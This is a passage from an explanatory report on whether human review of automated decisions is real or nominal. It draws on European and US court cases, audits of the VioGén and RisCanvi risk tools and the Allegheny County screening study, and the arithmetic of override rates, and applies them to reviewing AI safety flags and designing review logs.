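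The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human review more closely when it ruled on the appeal from the March 2021 decision on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, explains that closing an account had a legal effect because it ended the driver's contract, and that it affected drivers considerably because they could no longer work through the app. The court held that Uber had breached Article 22 for three of the four drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

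TaxiPoint, BDK Advokati and WageIndicator's *April 2023* between them report four gaps in Uber's evidence:

- **Qualifications.** The review team worked in Kraków, and Uber did not make clear what its members knew or what training they had.
- **Influence.** Uber's protocols told staff to analyse facts beyond the software's output, but the company did not explain how their work had affected these decisions.
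- **Contact.** The judges saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
- **Examples.** The judges had no cases or figures showing that the team ever spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. Neither side disputed that, and the judges found it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is reasonable evidence because it can give a reviewer information the software lacked, but it is not conclusive, since the interviewer may have already decided.

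Safety teams often cannot rely on interviews. If a reviewer asks a user whether he means to hurt his former supervisor, the question could alert him if he does. The team would need other evidence that a person had considered the case, such as a note showing that the reviewer had found the crime novel sixty messages earlier in the conversation and why the reviewer thought it did or did not explain the threat.

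None of the four gaps concerns time or motive, which the 2018 guidelines also leave out. A hurried team could have filled all four with training certificates, a sample of its reasons and a list of drivers it had called. The judgment therefore tests a company's records more strictly than its reviewers' working conditions.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention", which is a conclusion about what Uber had proved. A company with conscientious reviewers but poor records could have lost in the same way, and Uber continued to maintain that its staff had carried out a meaningful review. Later summaries often overstate the ruling. The drivers' union writes in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the court found the review "nothing more than a symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated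 data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case, similarly describes the reviews as only a symbolic act.

Ola, another ride-hailing company, had a simpler case in 2021. Its system marked some journeys as invalid and deducted money from drivers' pay. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers*, the District Court concluded from Ola's own explanation that no person had intervened before a deduction. Cases are harder to decide when a company has a review team and the two sides disagree about what it does.

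In 2026 the Dutch regulator, rather than a court, fined Uber mainly because its software temporarily suspended drivers before anyone looked at their cases. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the investigation, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" at that stage. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said it never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review. The regulator also found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings, which Uber denies. If the fine survives Uber's appeal, a company that suspends accounts first and reviews them later could break the law even if its reviewers are excellent.

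### Getting the evidence out of the company

A banned user cannot see what a reviewer read or how long the review took. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. A user would find it just as hard to prove that no human did. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on which side must supply the evidence.

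Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions with significant effects. The limit creates a circular problem, because users need the information to show that a review was nominal but are entitled to it only if the review was nominal. In 2021, the drivers lost both on whether the review was nominal and on their right to the information. They overcame this problem on appeal because the judges expected Uber to substantiate its claim that people had decided.

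Metikoš criticises the narrow reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally takes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request for information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. That approach would suit safety flags better because a user who knew what had triggered a flag could judge whether the reviewer had dealt with the right issue. This information would be useful whether the review was good or bad.

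The Court of Appeal required a real explanation where the right applied. Uber had to disclose the factors in the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The judges replied that Uber could protect its secrets by withholding some of the information rather than all of it.

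On 5 October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. The court put the penalties at €584,000, with another €4,000 for every further day. According to ADCU, Uber had supplied more information about its human review but nothing about the automated part of the decision. The penalty was therefore for withholding an explanation, though people often cite it alongside the "symbolic act" finding as if it were for the quality of the review.

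A Dutch court found that a third driver had received enough information, as TechCrunch reported in *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023). Uber had told him that a rule compared his number of rides with the number of cancellations for which he collected a fee. He also asked for the ratio at which Uber suspects a driver of fraud. The judge refused, accepting Uber's argument that drivers could then cheat safely by staying just below it. An AI company could make the same argument for keeping its classifier's threshold secret. It could still tell a banned user which conversation caused the ban and which rule it broke, which would be more useful for an appeal than the threshold.

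In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on 27 February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

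The judges ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure could work for a classifier that detects violent threats, since a company has good reason to keep its workings from users. But the explanation concerns the automated part of a decision, so even an accurate account of the classifier would not show whether a reviewer had read the conversation.

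### When the flag itself is the decision

The SCHUFA case before the Court of Justice concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and passes the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The agency gave her general information and argued that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

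The judges held on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. They relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for a decision, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the bank usually could not explain how the score was produced.

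*Automation Bias in the AI Act* reads this test as applying even if the responsible person has both formal and substantive power to decide. On that reading, a decision still falls under Article 22 if reviewers have authority over it but nearly always follow the score. The flag would count as the decision, and the company would need one of the article's exceptions. It would also have to offer the user human intervention afterwards, because the decision would still legally count as automated despite the review before the ban.

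Suppose a company bans 98 of every 100 users whom a detector flags. This closely resembles the loan refusals in SCHUFA, but the reviewers may be either following the detector or judging each case themselves and reaching the same result. If the flags were hash matches on known abuse images, careful reviewers would uphold almost all of them. But if only 72 of the 100 flags were correct, at least 26 of the 98 bans would be mistaken, and a judge would have good reason to think that the reviewers were following the detector. The SCHUFA judgment gives no method for distinguishing the two cases, so a company that wants to rely on its reviewers' independence needs evidence of the detector's precision that does not come from their verdicts.

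One can reasonably argue that SCHUFA does not apply to an AI company's own flags. The credit agency and the bank in that case were separate organisations, and each could say the other was responsible. A company that runs both the detector and the review team has all the information and cannot pass responsibility to anyone else.

An Austrian court case about job seekers weakens that argument. The AMS, Austria's public employment service, developed a system that estimated people's chances of finding work and sorted them into groups with high, medium and low prospects, which could affect the help they received. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban, partly because counsellors made the final decision on each person's group.

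In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It applied the SCHUFA test within a single organisation and held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if the calculated prospects largely determined the counsellors' choice. The lower court had to examine how the counsellors actually used the result, because their formal right to change it was not enough to show that they had made the decision themselves. A judge could ask the same about safety reviewers, although a chatbot ban differs from a public service's decision about whom to help.

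An earlier Dutch case concerned SyRI, a government system that linked databases to detect possible welfare fraud and produced "risk reports" flagging people who seemed worth investigating. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the District Court of The Hague held in 2020 that submitting a risk report had a significant effect on the person, though not a legal effect. That supports the view that a referral to the police can be significant before any officer acts on it. But the court left open whether SyRI's decisions were solely automated. It struck down the legislation for violating the right to private life, so it did not have to assess the human part of the process.

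More recent rulings have mainly extended the credit cases. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* mentions that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar firm that had run automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. A Dutch collective action against Uber is under way. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, alleges that software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human intervention. The case is unlikely to clarify how good a review must be, because the claimants say there was none.

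### Air passenger data

The ruling closest to safety flags came from a Belgian challenge to airline surveillance. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a government unit, which checks it automatically against databases and against criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff review each match and pass those that seem justified to the police or another authority. A safety flag that may lead to a police referral goes through almost the same steps.

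The flags were also about as unreliable as those in some safety queues. In *Ligue des droits humains*, case C-817/19, the Court of Justice noted in June 2022 that human reviewers had found at least five out of six people identified by automated processing in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches. This implies a precision of at most about 17%, based on the reviewers' own verdicts. That figure would be too low if they had mistakenly dismissed some dangerous passengers.

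The directive already required human review of each match, and the judges added detail to that duty. They treated the high error rate as a reason to demand more of the reviewers:

- Staff must examine every match individually and by non-automated means before passing it on.
- They need clear, precise rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.
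- They must also check that the automated processing does not discriminate.
- The unit must document its processing, including the human review, so that it can monitor itself and others can verify that it acted lawfully.
- The authority that receives a match may not act on the automated result alone, and where appropriate must give the reviewer's conclusion preference over it.

The second item is the most useful for a safety team. If reviewers are told only to "review the conversation", each has to invent a standard. Objective criteria might include whether the threat concerns a real person, whether the user has mentioned a plan or access to a weapon, and whether earlier messages offer another explanation. Two reviewers could still disagree about the man who lost his warehouse job, but a supervisor could see where and why.

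The duty to check for discrimination is harder to carry out in a queue, because a reviewer who sees one match at a time may not know that a criterion singles out a particular group. Someone has to compare many matches, including dismissed ones, and tell the reviewers the results.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention and review. The directive referred to "pre-determined" criteria, and an opaque system could make it impossible to understand why it had matched a passenger. A classifier whose settings stay fixed after training does not change its criteria, but it may still be opaque, so the judges' concern about explaining a match would remain.

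In the SyRI case, the District Court of The Hague cited an official advisory opinion on self-learning algorithms, in a passage quoted in *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024). According to the opinion, the human user does not understand why such a system identifies a link, and an authority that relies on the system even partly cannot properly justify its decisions. That is too sweeping for safety flags, because a reviewer can read a threatening message and judge it without knowing how the classifier works. The concern is stronger when a system flags an account for a pattern of behaviour that no single message shows.

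Two years before the passenger ruling, the Court of Justice set a similar requirement for communications data. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned laws that made telecoms companies automatically analyse traffic and location data to detect terrorist threats. These data show who communicated with whom, when and where, but not what they said. The Court required a person to re-examine any positive result individually before the authorities took a measure that harmed the user.

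Neither ruling binds a chatbot company that scans its own service, because both are about surveillance that governments require. The judges stated what the law demands but did not examine a sample of human reviews to see whether staff were meeting the standard. The passenger ruling is therefore a good source of requirements, but it is no evidence that reviewers who work under them decide well.

### Facial recognition in Wales

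South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. An officer checked each match, and the police approached a person only if the officer agreed with it. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned, challenged the practice. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019 and treated the officer's check as an important safeguard.

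The Court of Appeal of England and Wales disagreed in *Bridges v South Wales Police* in August 2020, holding that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the data protection impact assessment was deficient and that the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required.

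The police relied on the officer's check to answer the last point. The judges rejected this argument, partly because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying faces. The equality duty also required the police to investigate the software, and a later check by an officer could not replace that investigation.

An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated its reviewers as a reason not to test its detector. Reviewers can dismiss a false flag, but they may share the bias that produced it, and they never see the cases that a biased detector misses. *Bridges* does not settle how well officers have to check a match. The judges found the system unlawful without checking whether the officers' decisions were correct.

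### American cases on unopened files

US courts have examined whether anyone at a company opened a flagged file, but they did so to decide whether police needed a warrant to search it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own. Under the "private search" doctrine, police may repeat a private person's search without a warrant, but they need a warrant or another exception to go further.

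In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software found by hash matching that four images attached to a man's emails matched images its staff had already classified as child abuse material. Google automatically reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which sent the report to the police. An officer then opened the man's files without a warrant, though nobody at Google or the center had opened them.

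The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the officer had gone beyond the private search. Google's report gave only a general label, and the officer learned what the images showed by opening them. The judges overturned the conviction. A California appeals court had upheld the same search a year earlier, in a separate state prosecution of the same man.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024). It held that the police needed a warrant to open Maher's file, even though a Google employee had once looked at an identical image. His conviction still stood because the judges found that the police had acted in good faith. Two other circuits had earlier accepted similar searches. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that hash matching was reliable enough to make it virtually certain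 what the officer would find.

Human review has almost the opposite effect in these cases from the one it has in Europe. A European company wants to show that a person reviewed the flag so that its own decision is lawful. In the American circuits that follow *Wilson*, an employee who views the file weakens the user's privacy by making it easier for the police to open it without a warrant. Companies that want to help the police therefore have a reason to make sure someone opens each file before they report it.

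The employee does not have to exercise much judgement for this purpose. If an employee opens an image for a second and clicks "confirm", the police can generally look at what that person saw. The American test is easier to apply than a test of "meaningful" involvement because a log can show whether someone opened a file, but this also means a company could satisfy it with nominal review. The cases are also a poor guide to reviewing conversations, which take more interpretation than a known image.

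### What judges accepted as proof

Only two things persuaded the Dutch judges in the Uber litigation that a person had really decided: a description of Uber's procedure that the drivers did not contest, and an interview with a driver that neither side disputed. Both are weak measures of quality, because the description showed what the procedure was supposed to be and the interview showed that someone had spoken to the driver. No judge in either instance compared the reviewers' decisions with the correct answers or with what the software would have decided alone.

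After the 2023 judgment, a company cannot safely rely on an organisation chart, a protocol or a two-person rule to show that a person really decided. It needs records from each case showing who reviewed it, what they were qualified to judge, what they looked at beyond the flag, and how this affected the result. Such records would also meet much of the documentation duty in the passenger ruling. But reviewers can still fill them in without thinking, as Bainbridge describes plant operators doing with their logs.

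Judges may have asked so little about the quality of review because the claims usually concerned something else. The Uber drivers largely sought information, as did the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. SyRI and the passenger case were about privacy, *Bridges* was about privacy and equality, and the American defendants wanted to exclude evidence. A claimant could win any of these cases even if the review had been done well, and in some of them poor review would not have been enough to win.

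The people who brought these cases had also all been flagged or feared they would be. None was the victim of a threat that a reviewer had dismissed. A court that hears only from people who object to being flagged will naturally look for evidence that reviewers considered reasons to clear them, such as an interview or exonerating facts. The pending suits against OpenAI may require judges to consider the opposite mistake, failing to act on a real threat. In such cases, a company would need records of why its staff decided not to act.

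## What override records can and cannot show

Auditors, journalists and managers often rely on the override rate, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from what the automated system indicated. Anyone with access to a decision log can calculate it in minutes, while reading reviewers' reasons case by case is slow. Without other evidence, however, a rate near zero does not prove that review is nominal, and a high rate does not prove that reviewers think for themselves.

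Several much-cited figures come from public systems in Spain and the United States that estimate the risk of violence or child neglect. These systems predict what will happen over months or years, whereas a safety reviewer mostly judges a text that already exists. The same calculations apply to overrides in both settings, but how willing police officers or social workers are to override a score is only indirect evidence of how safety reviewers behave.

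### VioGén and the 95% figure

VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. A police officer marks each of 35 indicators on a questionnaire as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection the woman receives.

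Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. It concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are handing their judgement over to the system.

The figure is too weak to support that conclusion. Eticas took it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which predates the March 2019 questionnaire that the audit describes. The audit also restates the figure once as 95% of officers, which is a different claim. If officers leave 95% of scores unchanged, each may be changing one in twenty, or a few may be changing many while the rest change none.

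Eticas had no police data to check against. Spain's interior ministry did not approve its 2018 proposal for a free, confidential internal audit, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The auditors instead interviewed women who had been through the system, their lawyers and support organisations, and analysed a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. These sources can show how women experienced the police interview, but not how often an officer noticed a wrong score.

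Officers can raise a VioGén score but cannot lower it. If that rule already applied when Zurita Bayona counted the changes, officers raised the score in all 5% of cases where they changed it. Whether 5% is too few depends on how many scores were too low. If the software underestimated the risk in 5% of cases, officers may have corrected every underestimate. If it underestimated the risk in 20%, they left at least 15% of cases with a score that was too low. The audit does not report how often the software underestimated the risk.

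Underestimates matter a great deal because most women receive a low score. In 2021, 87% of the 69,469 active cases were in the two lowest levels. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the score, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. An override log would count her case as ordinary agreement. The Star also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall, and a single death cannot show how often officers accept a score they should have raised.

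The log also doesn't record how officers influence the score before it appears. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can mark a doubtful indicator as present, and the software will then produce a higher score that the officer agrees with. This is less likely in safety review, because reviewers seldom supply the detector's input. But a similar problem arises when a company retrains its classifier on reviewers' verdicts. The classifier gets better at predicting those verdicts, including the mistaken ones, so the override rate falls even though reviewers judge flags the same way as before.

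### RisCanvi and the choice of denominator

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate several risks, including reoffending and violence in prison. About 750 people work with it every day, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. About 100 of them are validators, who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, an official responsible for rehabilitation, estimated in an interview with AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

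AlgorithmWatch also gives accuracy figures from a 2014 official report. RisCanvi had rated 77% of the people who later reoffended as medium or high risk, but also 43% of those who did not. As a result, 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong.

Later data are similar for violent crime. The data firm Dribia audited the algorithm with access to the justice department's records. Its report, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), uses follow-up data to 2020 on people who left prison in 2015. The full version of RisCanvi had rated 27.7% of the violent reoffenders as high risk, and 9.9% of everyone else. Since 6.8% of the people in the data reoffended violently, these rates imply that about 17% of those rated high risk did so.

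Camps's 95% covers all results, most of which are low risk, so these figures together don't show that validators approve predictions that are wrong five times out of six. If 10 results in every 100 were high risk, validators could reject half of those and still agree with the algorithm 95 times out of 100. An AI company could produce an even more misleading figure by counting every unflagged conversation as a case in which its staff agreed with the detector.

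A prediction can also be reasonable and fail to come true. In Dribia's figures, people rated high risk committed new violent offences about three times as often as the others, so a validator could have good grounds for upholding the rating even though most of those people would not reoffend. A flag on a crime novel, by contrast, is already wrong when the reviewer reads it.

Neither of the two main audits measured the validators' decisions. Dribia examined 220,672 evaluations of 44,605 prisoners, but its error rates are for the algorithm's output alone, without the protocol that staff follow afterwards. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* relies on interviews and public data, and concludes that RisCanvi is neither reliable nor fair enough and that the professionals who use it often do not fully understand how it works. The psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped create RisCanvi, replied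 in Euronews (2024) that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015, the year Eticas analysed. Settling that dispute about the algorithm would not show whether validators catch its mistakes.

*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) draws on the VioGén and RisCanvi audits and concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. The audits do not support a claim that strong, because neither compares officials' decisions with the right answers. The paper's account of incentives is more persuasive. An official who contradicts the system has to justify the decision in writing and takes the blame if it goes wrong, while one who follows it can treat a bad result as a statistical error. These incentives could keep override rates low even among officials who notice mistakes.

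### A software fault in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

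Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had corrupted part of the tool's input. For example, database queries were returning zeros for families that had a history, so staff had seen some scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and analysed 11,802 reports where staff had been free to decide.

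Staff overrode the tool's mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of the cases that received it. Where the label appeared only because of the fault, they overrode it in 43%. The difference is modest but in the right direction, and staff achieved it even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

Staff did better when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, against about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, against 15% of the rest. The visits provide a useful check, but only on the reports that staff chose to investigate.

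De-Arteaga and colleagues found no equally clear pattern for scores that were too high but below the top of the scale. The staff seem to have been better at noticing a danger that the tool had underestimated than at recognising a false alarm. This is less encouraging than the study's overall result for a safety team that relies on reviewers mainly to remove false flags.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the staff resisted some of the errors. The staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, so they had access to the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either explanation because they were studying past decisions. A safety team could lose the second advantage as it hires people who have only ever worked with flags. The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of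 staff without the automated system's help, which could show whether this has happened.

The study counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the model should have calculated. A model with perfect input can still misjudge a family, and the study did not test whether staff notice that. Even so, it is much better evidence than either of the 95% figures, because the accidental fault let the researchers compare overrides of sound scores with overrides of faulty ones.

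### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate includes both correct flags that reviewers wrongly dismiss and false flags that they rightly dismiss. Its formula uses the detector's precision p, the chance s that a reviewer confirms a correct flag, and the chance c that the reviewer dismisses a false one.

override rate = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

Suppose a careful reviewer and a random reviewer each handle 1,000 flags, of which 950 are correct and 50 are false (p = 0.95). The careful reviewer confirms 98% of the correct flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones (s = 0.98, c = 0.90). The random reviewer dismisses 6.4% of all flags without reading any (s = 0.936, c = 0.064).

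| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags dismissed | 19 | 61 |
| False flags dismissed | 45 | 3 |
| Total overrides | 64 | 64 |
| False flags upheld | 5 | 47 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 6.4%, but the random reviewer penalises about nine times as many harmless users and dismisses three times as many real threats. A reviewer who dismissed all 50 false flags and 14 correct ones would also have this rate, as would one who dismissed 64 correct flags and no false ones.

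Now suppose that precision is 8%, as in the background example, so that 80 of 1,000 flags are correct and 920 are false. The careful reviewer would override about 830 flags. A reviewer who still overrode only 64 would confirm the other 936, and at least 856 of those confirmations would be mistakes because only 80 flags are correct. In this queue, a low override rate alone proves that review has failed.

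If the override rate is lower than the share of flags that are false, the reviewer has wrongly upheld at least the difference. If it is higher, the reviewer has wrongly dismissed at least the difference. The table applies this rule to an override rate of 6.4% at four levels of precision.

| Precision | Careful reviewer's override rate | Fewest possible errors at an override rate of 6.4%, per 1,000 flags |
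|---|---|---|
| 8% | 83% | 856 false flags upheld |
| 16% | 76% | 776 false flags upheld |
| 72% | 27% | 216 false flags upheld |
| 95% | 6.4% | 14 correct flags dismissed |

The rule gives only a minimum, so a rate that looks right does not prove that the review was good. In the queue with 8% precision, one reviewer could reach 830 overrides by dismissing 830 false flags and no correct ones, while another could reach the same total by dismissing 750 false flags and all 80 dangerous conversations. The override rate depends mostly on how a reviewer treats the more common kind of flag. It is a poor measure of how they treat the rarer kind, where a reviewer working from habit is most likely to go wrong.

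The EDPS recommends presuming that decisions are automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Heavy reliance is a good reason for suspicion, but frequent agreement does not prove that a reviewer is relying heavily on the system. The careful reviewer judges every flag in the more precise queue and still agrees with 93.6% of them.

### Seeded test cases

Seeded test cases can show how reviewers treat the rarer kind of flag. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images, a method called threat image projection. Almost every real bag is harmless, so a screener might otherwise go for months without seeing a weapon, and nobody would know whether they could still spot one.

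The right test cases depend on what share of the flags in the queue are correct. If 95% are correct, the company should add false flags, because reviewers may have stopped looking for them. If only 8% are correct, it should add dangerous conversations.

Twenty false flags are enough to tell the two reviewers apart in the more precise queue. The careful reviewer should dismiss about 18 of them and the random reviewer about one. If the company sets the cutoff at ten dismissals, each reviewer has less than one chance in a million of being misclassified. Twenty correct flags would be a much poorer test, because the careful reviewer would confirm all 20 about two times in three and the random reviewer about one time in four.

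Such a small test cannot rank reviewers who are closer in ability. Suppose the company passes anyone who dismisses at least 16 of the 20 false flags. About 4% of reviewers who normally dismiss 90% of false flags would fail, and 24% of those who normally dismiss only 70% would pass. A company should pool results over several months or across a team before it makes these closer comparisons.

Test results can also correct a precision figure that rests on the reviewers' own verdicts. Rearranging the formula gives

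p = (c − override rate) / (s + c − 1)

At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the image classifier's high-confidence flags, an override rate of 28%. If those reviewers were as accurate as the careful reviewer, the classifier's true precision was about 70%. If they confirmed 98% of the correct flags but dismissed only half of the false ones, precision was about 46%. If a reviewer decides at random, s + c equals 1 and the formula gives no estimate, because random verdicts contain no information about precision.

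Realistic test cases are harder to make for safety flags than for X-ray screening. An X-ray image either contains a fake gun or doesn't, but people may disagree about whether a message from a man who has lost his warehouse job is a threat. Test cases therefore need answers that later events or a panel of specialists have settled. If the company takes the answers from the review team's past verdicts, it will measure only whether reviewers agree with their colleagues. If it uses only obvious cases, it will learn whether reviewers are paying attention but not whether they have good judgement. Someone also has to intercept any test case that a reviewer escalates before it reaches the police.

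### Evidence from real cases

In a blind second review, a colleague re-examines real flags without seeing the first verdict, so reviewers have no artificial cases to recognise. Suppose a careful colleague re-examines 100 flags that the first reviewer dismissed from the queue where 95% of flags are correct. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the colleague will also dismiss about 64 of the flags if the first reviewer was careful, but only about 6 if the first reviewer decided at random.

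The overall agreement rate would show little of that difference. A careful reviewer would agree with another careful reviewer on about 95% of all flags and with the random reviewer on about 88%. Organisations that follow the EDPS checklist document agreement between operators, and they would learn more by reporting it separately for upheld and dismissed flags.

An auditor can check written reasons against the conversation if the reasons are specific. "Reviewed in context, no threat found" would fit any dismissed flag, but an auditor can verify a reason like "The user introduced the supervisor as a character in message 4, and the setting matches the novel's plot." A useful measure is the share of reasons that cite something outside the flagged passage. A reviewer can still decide on impulse and search for a supporting detail afterwards, so the auditor should also look for evidence that the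 reviewer ignored.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Because many users never appeal, these data are compatible with a wide range of error rates. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, which was 0.37% of all bans. The share of all bans that were wrong would be 0.37% if every user who did not appeal deserved the ban, and 10.6% if those users were wrongly banned as often as the ones who appealed.

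Both estimates depend on the appeals team having decided correctly. If appeals reviewers see the original verdict and repeat it, the reversal rate will stay low, and the company may mistake this for accuracy at the first stage. The company should also separate reversals that correct a mistake from those based on new information from the user, since the first reviewer may have judged correctly on what was then available.

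Studies of reviewed cases cannot find the threats that the detector missed. Catalan prisons have a version of this problem. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reports that about four in five prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment. Validators could have judged every RisCanvi result perfectly without affecting those cases.

Reviewers who read unflagged conversations at random would find very few missed threats, but a company can have them concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 50 of the 100 missed conversations in the background example are among the 50,000 that came closest to being flagged. A reviewer reading from those 50,000 would find on average one dangerous conversation in every 1,000, compared with one in about 100,000 in a random sample.

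A small random sample is still worth keeping because a detector may give a very low score to a kind of threat it does not recognise. The two academics whose study Ara describes advised the Catalan government to reconsider what counts as a risk factor, not just move the cut-off point. Similarly, lowering a safety detector's threshold will not help much if it has never learned to recognise, for example, threats in a particular dialect.

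### What a usable record contains

A log that contains only "upheld" or "overridden" cannot support any of these checks. It also needs to record how the case reached the reviewer, what the reviewer knew and could do, and what happened afterwards.

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Detector flag, user report, sample of unflagged material or seeded test, with the last two hidden from the reviewer | Keeps tests and samples out of the ordinary override rate |
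| Detector output | Label, score, model version and threshold in force | Separates changes in the detector from changes in reviewers |
| Material opened | Messages, files and account history, with times | Lets an auditor check what the reviewer could have known |
| First judgement | The reviewer's view before the score appears | Measures how far the score changes minds |
| Available choices | Every action open to the reviewer in this case | Exposes one-sided powers |
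| Verdict on the flag | Correct, false or uncertain | Supplies the override rate |
| Action | The reviewer's recommendation, the final action and the person who changed it | Identifies sound judgements that a manager or the software blocked |
| Reasons | Decisive passages and the best evidence against the verdict | Allows a check against the conversation |
| Second review | The verdict, and whether the second reviewer knew the first one | Separates independent agreement from deference |
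| Later outcome | Appeal, reversal and its cause, new flags or known harm, after a fixed interval | Connects decisions with results |

Both Spanish systems show why some of these fields are necessary. An analyst who did not know that VioGén officers can only raise a score would misread every override figure from that system. For one RisCanvi assessment, Dribia found that the running software used a threshold of 0.97, while the documentation gave 3.20. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have been wrong about which prisoners the algorithm rated as high risk.

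Override records need separate fields for the verdict and the action because a reviewer can agree with a flag but reject the penalty. For example, a message may break a rule against threats but come from a frightened teenager who needs help more than a ban. If a single button records both decisions, the reviewer's disagreement with the penalty will look like disagreement with the detector.

Reviewers should give reasons for every verdict, not only for overrides. They could limit the extra work by marking the decisive passages and adding a sentence about them.

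Later outcomes are the easiest field to neglect because nobody knows them when the reviewer closes the case. Dribia had to use prison incident records to determine whether an incident had occurred within six months of each evaluation, and it recommended collecting this information systematically. An AI company could check after six months whether the same account had been flagged again or the police had contacted the company about it. The company will rarely learn what happened with a user who left, so an empty field does not show that the dismissal was correct.

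Analysts should also break the results down by language, region and subject. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A single override rate for all defendants would have hidden this difference. The detailed log creates a privacy risk because it records who read which private messages and why. The company can reduce that risk by storing references to passages instead of copies and by letting analysts work without users' names.

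### When the override rate becomes a target

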